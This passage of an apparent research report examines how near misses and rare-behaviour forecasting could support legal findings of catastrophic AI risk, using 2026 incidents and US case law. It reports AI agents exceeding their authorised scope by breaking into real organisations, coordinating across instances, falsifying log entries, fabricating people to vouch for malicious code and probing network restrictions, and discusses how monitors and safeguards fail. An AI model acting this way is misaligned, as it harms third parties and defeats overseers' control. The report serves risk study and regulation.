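The programme now uses much more detailed computer models of each plant. A second analyst checks every evaluation, and plant owners get 30 days to comment on any precursor. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and analysts ruled out 85% of them at the first screening. The analysts identified ten precursors that year, one of them from an inspection rather than a report.

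Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A reporting system that captured only the other 72 would look almost complete but miss most of the risk. A capture rate that high would satisfy an agency counting ordinary injuries, but it is not enough for estimating the risk of severe accidents.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Precursor analysis starts from events that have occurred. AI developers can also run a model many times to estimate how often it would do something it has not yet done in testing. These estimates matter because a model tested on 1,000 questions might then answer billions. If a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

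A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison 9,999 times and then comply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied this kind of rare failure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability that each test question would produce the unwanted answer. A few questions are much more likely than the rest to produce it, so they looked at how the highest probability rises as the number of questions grows.

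Their method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It converts each question's probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

Near the dangerous end of the distribution, these scores should follow a straight line:

log(1 ÷ *n*) ≈ *a* × score + *b*

Here 1 ÷ *n* is the share of questions with at least that score, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. They then extend the line to much larger values of *n*.

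In practice, each tenfold increase in questions shrinks −log *p* by the same factor. The invented example below uses a factor of 0.75.

| Number of questions | Probability for the worst question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had another model write 100,000 questions. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared it with the result for the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any answer that would help someone make the substance.

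The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A regulator would need to know whether a given forecast was among that 28%.

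The method's estimate was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time. So a model's typical behaviour was a poor guide to its worst behaviour, just as BP's injury rate was a poor guide to its risk of a severe accident.

In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any question would get an answer with the keyword more than half the time. The forecasts also did fairly well at predicting when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. However, these tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently when carrying out a real task.

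In these results, the number of questions increases at most about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. The researchers think this requires only a little more extrapolation, because the line is drawn on a logarithmic scale. But a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended, and nobody has checked the method over a millionfold increase.

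The test questions also came from the same source as the questions in the simulated deployment. Real users try new tricks when old ones fail, and they find uses that the developer never tested. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out, the method requires access to the kinds of input the model will receive in use. That paper addresses a smaller part of the problem, measuring the tiny probability of a harmful answer to a single question without asking it millions of times. Its technique steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, so an answer made 10,000 times more likely counts as one ten-thousandth of a case.

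Even an accurate forecast would cover only the first step toward a disaster. It could estimate how often a model gives out instructions for making a poison, but not how many recipients would succeed in making it.

### When nothing has happened

Sometimes a company has no failures to analyse at all. Statisticians have a simple formula for this case, called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about:

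3 ÷ *n*

The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no events, to 5% and solving for *p*. It is a good approximation when *n* is above about 30.

If an AI agent completes 10,000 test runs without breaking out of its test environment, the true breakout rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers run the agent 10 million times a year, that rate would mean 3,000 breakouts a year. To show with the same confidence that customers should expect no more than one a year, the developer would need 30 million clean runs.

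The runs also have to be independent and similar to real use. Repeating one task 10,000 times shows little about other tasks. The rule applies only to the system that the developer tested, so the count of runs strictly restarts at zero for each new version. A developer could argue that the new version is nearly the same as the old one, but that is an engineering claim that the old test runs cannot prove.

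US nuclear power shows how much a changing system complicates the calculation. Since Three Mile Island, American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another case of core damage. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of core damage at about 0.75 per 1,000 reactor-years. At the rate Minarick and Kukielka estimated, there should have been 7 to 18 accidents in that time.

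The accident before 1980 is evidence against the industry's 1982 view that the rate was 30 times lower. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the roughly 400 reactor-years before 1980 would have been about 6% at most. The NRC ordered many changes after the accident, so the higher estimate may have been roughly right for plants before those changes and the lower one for plants after them. A single average over the whole period would not describe either group.

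### How people read near misses

People often take a near miss as evidence that a system is safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions and took the same risks in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or succeeded only because of good luck. Participants rated the manager almost as highly after the lucky success as after the ordinary one, and well above the manager whose mission failed.

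In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same estimate of the danger. They seem to have accepted that estimate but still felt safer.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when a description of a near miss stressed how close it had come to disaster. An agency that receives only the company's own account should expect that account to emphasise that the safeguard worked.

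A working safeguard is some evidence of safety, and the rule of three shows roughly how much. Suppose a company reports 20 near misses and the same monitoring system stopped all of them. The rule is only approximate at 20 trials, but the exact 95% upper limit on the monitor's failure rate is about 14%. If the true rate were that high, another 20 attempts would lead to nearly three accidents on average. The monitor would have to stop about 300 near misses, with no failures, to bring the limit down to 1%.

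Nuclear history shows the danger of treating near misses as reassuring. In September 1977, a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the reactor survived. The NRC estimates that the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators misread what was happening until the core was damaged.

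### What AI would have to supply

The table lists what each method needs and how far AI systems can provide it.

| Method | What it needs | Does AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich's ratio | Minor and severe accidents with the same causes, in a stable proportion | No, not across whole incident databases |
| Precursor analysis | A known path to disaster, known safeguards, and failure rates that allow for shared causes | Partly, for the controls around an AI agent |
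| Tail extrapolation | Test inputs that resemble real use, and a regular pattern among the worst results | For some behaviours, if the provider shares data on use |
| Rule of three | Many independent trials of an unchanged system | In testing, but seldom for long in real use |

Engineers understand how a reactor core melts far better than anyone understands how an AI catastrophe would unfold. An analyst can describe the first steps when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as happened in 2026. The agent has to get out of its environment, find a weakness and avoid detection. The steps from one break-in to mass casualties are mostly guesswork. A regulator could make the analysis more reliable by choosing an earlier end point, such as an agent operating outside its developer's control, much as the NRC estimates core damage without having to predict how many people would die.

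Developers can list the safeguards around an agent, such as restricted permissions, network filters, automatic monitors and human approval. They can also measure how often each safeguard fails by attacking it themselves, without waiting for a real incident. But these measurements are useful only if the safeguards were on and working at the time of the incident, so an agency would need records of when each safeguard was off or broken.

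Assuming that failures are independent is a bigger problem. If three pumps each fail once in 100 attempts for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. Real pumps have failed together much more often than that. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, tiny beads of resin leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency pumps. AI safeguards can also share a weakness, especially when a developer uses one language model to monitor another trained on much the same data.

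In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks out of its test environment once in 100 runs, and its monitor missed 1% of the misbehaviour in ordinary tests. If the monitor misses breakouts at the same rate, one will go unnoticed once in 10,000 runs. But if a tenth of breakouts use a technique that the monitor never recognises, and it misses 1% of the rest, one will go unnoticed about once in 900 runs. The developer's tests would not reveal the difference unless they included that technique.

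Copies of the same model are not independent either, since a thousand agents with identical weights and instructions may all make the same mistake on the same day. A capable agent that meets one barrier may also look for a way around it, which a leaking valve cannot do, so the barrier failure rate that a developer measured against a weaker agent may be far too low for its successor.

NRC analysts can use decades of data because a reactor runs for 40 years or more and changes slowly. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the programme focuses on the risk from all operating plants over a period, not from individual ones. An AI regulator could similarly combine near misses from several developers, which would give it more events to analyse. But the result would be an average across different models and safeguards. If the regulator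 wanted to restrict one model, its developer could reasonably object that the average is weak evidence of that model's risk.

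## The 2026 AI agent incidents examined as near misses

In the summer of 2026, two AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The agents took data and credentials, but neither developer reported any deaths or injuries. The developers kept transcripts of the agents' actions, so these near misses are far better documented than most entries in incident databases, and a regulator can learn more from them.

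### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it between 11 and 13 July while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They opened a draft change to the company's source code, but it never reached a released product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

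*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were communicating with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the total was at least 20,000, at most about 3.5% took part. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

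Because the agents recruited one another, an analyst should treat the 700 as one event with a shared cause, not as 700 separate failures.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, the investigation connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

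Agents had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and added new restrictions, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. Like the overfilled towers at Texas City, these events involved some of the same steps as the later accident.

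It is less clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face says it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts support this. But many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, had already stopped at around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why. An analyst who gave Hugging Face's defences all the credit might therefore overrate them.

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. These included filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standard instructions that customers' agents receive, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but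 it did not test this.

### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

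Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors, and the investigators worried that the agents' summaries were too charitable to the agents under investigation. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. A regulator that uses an agent's logs as evidence should therefore check whether the agent could have altered them.

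The selection of transcripts also affected what METR could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that it had picked for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196 from a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel. The larger set gave a much fuller picture of the attack, but it still left out agents that never made contact with the others, so METR could not use it to find out what distinguished those agents from the ones that took part.

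The two reports explain the agents' behavior differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, so the difference hardly affects the finding of harm, but it shows that two groups with access to the same company's records can explain the same event differently. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its claims, including those about the extent of the damage.

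### The three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, so there were three victims.

In the four runs, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Through the package, it obtained a security company's credentials and used them to enter more of that company's systems. An internal research model compromised an online application belonging to the third victim, another company.

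The earliest incident took place in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic would probably not have learned of the incidents if it had waited for the victims to complain.

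The incidents ended in different ways. The public registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. The research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that it had reached a real system but continued in all four runs, and Anthropic does not describe any safeguard that interrupted it.

The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring it uses for customers. It had also told the models they had no internet access, when in fact they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic says its customer safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

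Anthropic investigated the incidents with Irregular, and both companies had contributed to the error. Anthropic was also discussing an outside review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, summarises news coverage of Anthropic's disclosure, so it does not provide independent confirmation. Like Anthropic, the entry attributes the event to misconfigured test environments.

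Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every reviewed run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test. All six runs involved Irregular's environment, so if the total includes runs in other environments, the rate in Irregular's must have been higher. Anthropic did not say how many runs took place in Irregular's environment.

### Ten runs out of 122

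The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and had failed only because people were vigilant.

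Because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, it is possible to calculate a rate:

10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2%

With so few events, the usual "plus or minus" margin of error is unreliable. The Wilson interval is better suited to small counts:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The same formula gives the intervals for the individual models.

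| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate depends on how often AISI ran each model. Without Mythos 5, it would have been one run in 79, or 1.3%. A rule aimed at one model would therefore need that model's own rate, even though that rate has a wider interval.

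The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left online. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, so dividing 19 by 122 would be even more misleading than dividing the number of runs with such actions by 122.

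The 8.2% rate applies only to AISI's test conditions. AISI gave the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' filters, and set a difficult hacking task without telling the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Changing any of these conditions could change the rate, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The rate therefore cannot be multiplied by the number of times customers run an agent to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

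AISI's rate is also hard to compare with Anthropic's one in 23,500. It is about 1,900 times higher, but AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. By Anthropic's standard, only one of AISI's ten runs might count, or none. According to a diagram in AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), an agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment of the person who tested its code.

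### What a catastrophe would still have needed

The three cases differ in how much is established and how far each was from a disaster.

| Case | Established | Inferred | What a catastrophe would still have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents took data and credentials and controlled part of the company's infrastructure | Customer safeguards would have prevented the attack | A target whose failure could kill people or cost billions, and agents that set out to damage it |
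| Anthropic's tests | Models broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed | The models would have stopped if Anthropic had described the environment correctly | Access to far more important systems, and a move from taking data to causing damage |
| AISI's tests | Agents tried to deceive real people, who did not fall for it | A more capable agent might have succeeded | Acceptance of the malicious code, its spread to critical systems, and serious damage once there |

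A precursor analysis would need probabilities for these missing steps. Nobody has published them, and they are hard to estimate from the incidents because the agents never reached those steps.

A regulator that chose an earlier end point, such as an agent operating outside its developer's control, would have to define it carefully. The Hugging Face attack might count as the accident itself, since OpenAI's agents were attacking another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge. But if losing control means losing the ability to stop an agent, the attack was a near miss, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. It shut down that family of research models within three days of discovering the connection on 20 July, apart from one version that it found on 29 July.

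### Precursors or configuration errors?

Anthropic states the configuration-error view most strongly, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure means the model itself did not act as people intended. Anthropic argues that its models were told to attack a simulated target and reasonably thought the real targets were part of the simulation. It found no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own.

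Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, takes a similar view of the AISI incident. He finds the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and lack of filters. Even Hugging Face, one of the victims, saw no malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

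AISI says it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It sees its own incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that capable agents may cause harm by exceeding what anyone authorised, even when nobody is misusing them. This is close to calling the incidents precursors of a loss of control, although AISI also warns that its test design partly enabled the behaviour.

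OpenAI's position combines parts of both readings. Its technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

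Configuration errors explain how Claude could reach outside organisations, but they do not fully explain why some agents kept going. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned task. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Opus 4.7 realised in all four runs that the system was real. Anthropic's account first says that the model decided in two of these runs that the real company must be part of the exercise, but later gives this as the reason it continued in every run where it realised the system was real. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy because Anthropic withheld those transcripts to protect the victim.

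The "outlier" argument also has a weakness, because impossible tasks are not confined to hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent was working on a spreadsheet during training and could not open some linked files. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to get around its network restrictions. Customers often give agents tasks with broken links or missing files, although OpenAI's customer safeguards would make a similar attempt less likely.

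The agents' lack of malice is only limited reassurance, because an agent that attacks other companies to finish its task could still do serious damage and be hard to stop. But none of these agents is known to have pursued any goal beyond success in its test, so their behavior fell far short of the more extreme predictions about loss of control.

A broader experiment suggests that unsanctioned behaviour depends on both the situation and the model. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 features of the environment affected such behaviour in 23 language models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that the researchers considered them relevant to risks from misaligned AI, and six were not. The two groups contributed about equally to the models' behaviour. This makes it hard to dismiss such behaviour as purely accidental or to treat every instance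 as evidence of strategic intent.

Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, because only its most recent one stopped when it identified the target as real. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 but took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

It is also unclear how common the problem is across the industry. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that these did not establish an industry pattern but did show the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's incident adds less evidence than a fully independent third case would, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's incidents. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to reconcile with the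 Hugging Face case, in which the victim detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs taught it to misbehave. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. Researchers could start by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the environment, with clear instructions about which systems were real and off limits. If the agents then stayed out of the off-limits systems, that would support the configuration-error reading. But OpenAI deactivated the main research model after the attack and restricted access to it, and METR was never able to run it.

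## Whether near misses can support a legal finding of catastrophic risk

The break-ins of summer 2026 killed nobody, so a regulator that used them to show a risk of catastrophe would be asking a court to accept a prediction. Courts have reviewed predictions about chemicals, swimming-pool slides, gas pipelines and nuclear waste. Their decisions suggest that near misses can justify requiring a company to report or run tests, and sometimes to add a safeguard. Near misses alone would rarely justify a ban.

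### Benzene and "significant" risk

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had found a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), in a decision announced by Justice Stevens.

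Four of the nine justices agreed that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the old limit, and a fifth voted against the rule for a different reason. Justice Stevens added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that such a risk existed. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

OSHA had to show that the risk was probably significant, but not that any worker would probably die. Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant, unlike a one-in-a-billion chance from a drink of chlorinated water. By that reasoning, an AI regulator would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is probably high enough to count as significant, but not that a catastrophe is probable.

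OSHA had complained that any such burden would force it to wait for deaths. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality answered that the requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could use conservative assumptions, which risk too much protection rather than too little, if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. OSHA's mistake was not trying to make the finding. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's petrol example, so OSHA might have built its case on the industry's own figure. OSHA later calculated the risk itself and, in 1987, brought back the limit of 1 part per million.

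The allowance for conservative assumptions would help an AI regulator less than it helped OSHA. It rests partly on a clause in OSHA's statute that lets the agency act on the "best available evidence", and an AI statute might lack such a clause. OSHA also started from known deaths. One study had found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers, and OSHA needed assumptions only to estimate the risk at lower doses. An AI regulator would have to use small harms to infer the risk of a far larger one that nobody has seen.

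### Eleven paralysed sliders

In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the Fifth Circuit reviewed a rule about a rare but severe injury. Adults who went headfirst down a swimming-pool slide could hit the bottom of the pool and break their necks. Judge Roney (1978) noted that the Commission had found no more than 11 cases of paraplegia in six years, with over 350,000 slides in use. An industry body put the risk to slide users at about one in 10 million, lower than an average person's risk of being killed by lightning.

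The court struck down the rule because the CPSC had not shown that its measures would work, not because the risk was too small. It considered paralysis so severe that almost any standard "which actually promised to reduce it" would seem reasonably necessary. The CPSC required a warning sign on new slides but never tested the sign. A member of the industry committee had spent two days testing an earlier version and concluded that signs would be "of limited effectiveness".

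The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also recommended putting large slides in deep water. This protects headfirst sliders, but small children could drown, so the CPSC required a chain across the ladder to keep them off. The only test of the chain took place in a consultant's back garden, with the neighbours' children. The court set aside the requirements for the sign, the chain and the installation instructions, and left the rest of the standard in force. The CPSC published revisions that December.

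Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought the majority had asked for too much evidence about the signs. He wrote that it takes little proof to show that some first-time adult sliders will heed a warning, and that the CPSC only had to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. He would have rejected the sign requirement only because the CPSC had no reliable evidence of its cost. His view of the evidence seems more sensible for a cheap precaution, but a regulator would be unwise to count on it.

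Roney also described an earlier case in which the CPSC failed to prove that plastic toy mouthpieces posed an unreasonable risk, because nobody had reported an injury and the agency relied on a simulated "bite test" that it had not shown to be reliable. An AI regulator that relied entirely on laboratory tests would also have to show that those tests were reliable.

### A threat without a record

In *National Fuel Gas Supply Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Kavanaugh (2006) distinguished a theoretical threat from a record of abuse. A gas pipeline is often a local monopoly, and it can use that position to favour its sister companies, for instance by telling them about spare capacity before it tells their rivals. In 1988 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) restricted dealings between pipelines and the sister companies that market gas. FERC had a plausible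 theory and many documented abuses, and the D.C. Circuit largely upheld the rule in 1992.

In 2004 FERC extended the restrictions to other sister companies, such as gas producers and processors, although it had estimated that compliance could cost the industry $240 million a year. It again claimed to have a record of abuse. The court reviewed that record and found that the enforcement cases all involved marketing companies, which the old rule already covered. The one case about another kind of company did not support the extension, because the D.C. Circuit had already found that the company's link to the pipeline was unrelated to the alleged abuse. The supporting comments from state regulators, consumer advocates and the Federal Trade Commission's staff described what pipelines could do but gave no example of a pipeline doing it.

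FERC's lawyers argued that a lack of documented abuses did not mean there had been none. The court called this a truism and said that if such abuses were hard to detect, FERC would have to explain why it had received so many complaints about marketing companies before it regulated them.

The court sent the rule back without deciding whether a theoretical threat could ever justify it alone. Kavanaugh listed what FERC would have to explain if it relied only on the threat, including why a mere danger justified such costly rules and why individual complaints could not deal with the problem. FERC also lost because it had offered the theory and the record together. Once the record failed, the court could not assume that FERC would have adopted the rule on the theory alone. An agency with one strong ground and one weak one should therefore say explicitly that it would make the same rule on the strong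 ground alone.

A mismatch like the one in FERC's evidence is the greater threat to an AI rule. Reports of agents breaking into computers do not show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, even though both dangers count as catastrophic risks.

### Predictions that need no experiment

FERC had done better in an earlier case. In *Associated Gas Distributors v. FERC* (1987), pipelines argued that the agency had changed their pricing rules without facts connecting the old prices to the problems it wanted to fix. The D.C. Circuit replied that an agency need not run an experiment before it predicts that "an unsupported stone will fall", or that competition will normally lower prices. Courts may not demand data for every proposition behind a policy choice. The court also noted that the pipelines had not named any specific fact that needed more support.

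Under this principle, an AI regulator could say without a study that an agent with no network connection cannot attack a company over the internet. The principle does not cover the prediction that an agent that broke into a software company will one day disable a power grid, because informed people disagree about it. The same court had warned in 1984 that economic theory alone cannot replace substantial evidence.

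The Supreme Court went further in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. Nobody could prove this because no permanent storage site existed. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption and held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. It reaffirmed this deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental review of a railway in Utah.

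Both decisions concern a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects before approving a project. Neither agency used its prediction to restrict anyone, and in the nuclear case the uncertain prediction was that there would be no harm. An AI developer would argue that judges should review a prediction more closely when an agency uses it to take away a company's right to sell its product. The Fifth Circuit did so in the slide case, although the statute there required "substantial evidence", which courts then considered a stricter test.

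### Enough doubt to order a test

The most useful decision for an AI regulator is probably *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, in which Chief Judge Wald (1988) upheld an order that made companies test 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid used to make other chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical if it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, but could order tests if the chemical merely "may present" one and the existing data were insufficient.

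Manufacturers argued that the EPA still had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the EPA would not need a test if it could already show that. The court required only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion, though this had to be more than a hunch.

The evidence in the case was modest:

- About 400 workers handled the acid at two manufacturing plants and roughly 100 processing plants, and no federal rule made them wear gloves.
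- The industry's own survey of glove use backfired, because a quarter of the companies that replied said that the acid occasionally touched workers' skin.
- Animal studies suggested harm to the foetus and the liver. The EPA admitted that some of them were flawed, and two had used doses 10 to 30 times what a worker might receive in a spill.

The court let the EPA infer exposure from how people handled the chemical, without a documented case of harm to a worker. It also accepted that a rare accident could be enough if one dose might injure a foetus.

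Records of the 2026 incidents are stronger evidence than this in one respect, because they show agents entering real companies' systems. If a statute let an agency order tests of any model that "may present" a catastrophic risk, such incidents would probably meet that standard for the kind of model involved. They would be much weaker grounds for testing a model with no hacking ability.

### Deference after 2024

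Wald relied on the *Chevron* doctrine to accept the EPA's reading of "may present". *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that doctrine and requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, however, and old decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain precedents.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would decide without deference whether a "foreseeable" risk can include an event that has never happened. If it can, the court would review with deference the government's finding that a particular model poses such a risk. Developers will therefore try to turn factual disputes into disputes about what the statute means. Congress could limit this by defining the terms precisely, or by expressly authorizing an agency to define them, which *Loper Bright* allows within limits.

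The chemical case might have come out the same way without *Chevron*. Congress had written two standards into the same Act, and the House committee's report explained that the one for testing was lower. A court looking for the best reading would probably still have found that "may present" requires less proof than "presents". A regulator could not make that argument under an AI statute with a single standard for every kind of duty.

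### Rules that grew out of near misses

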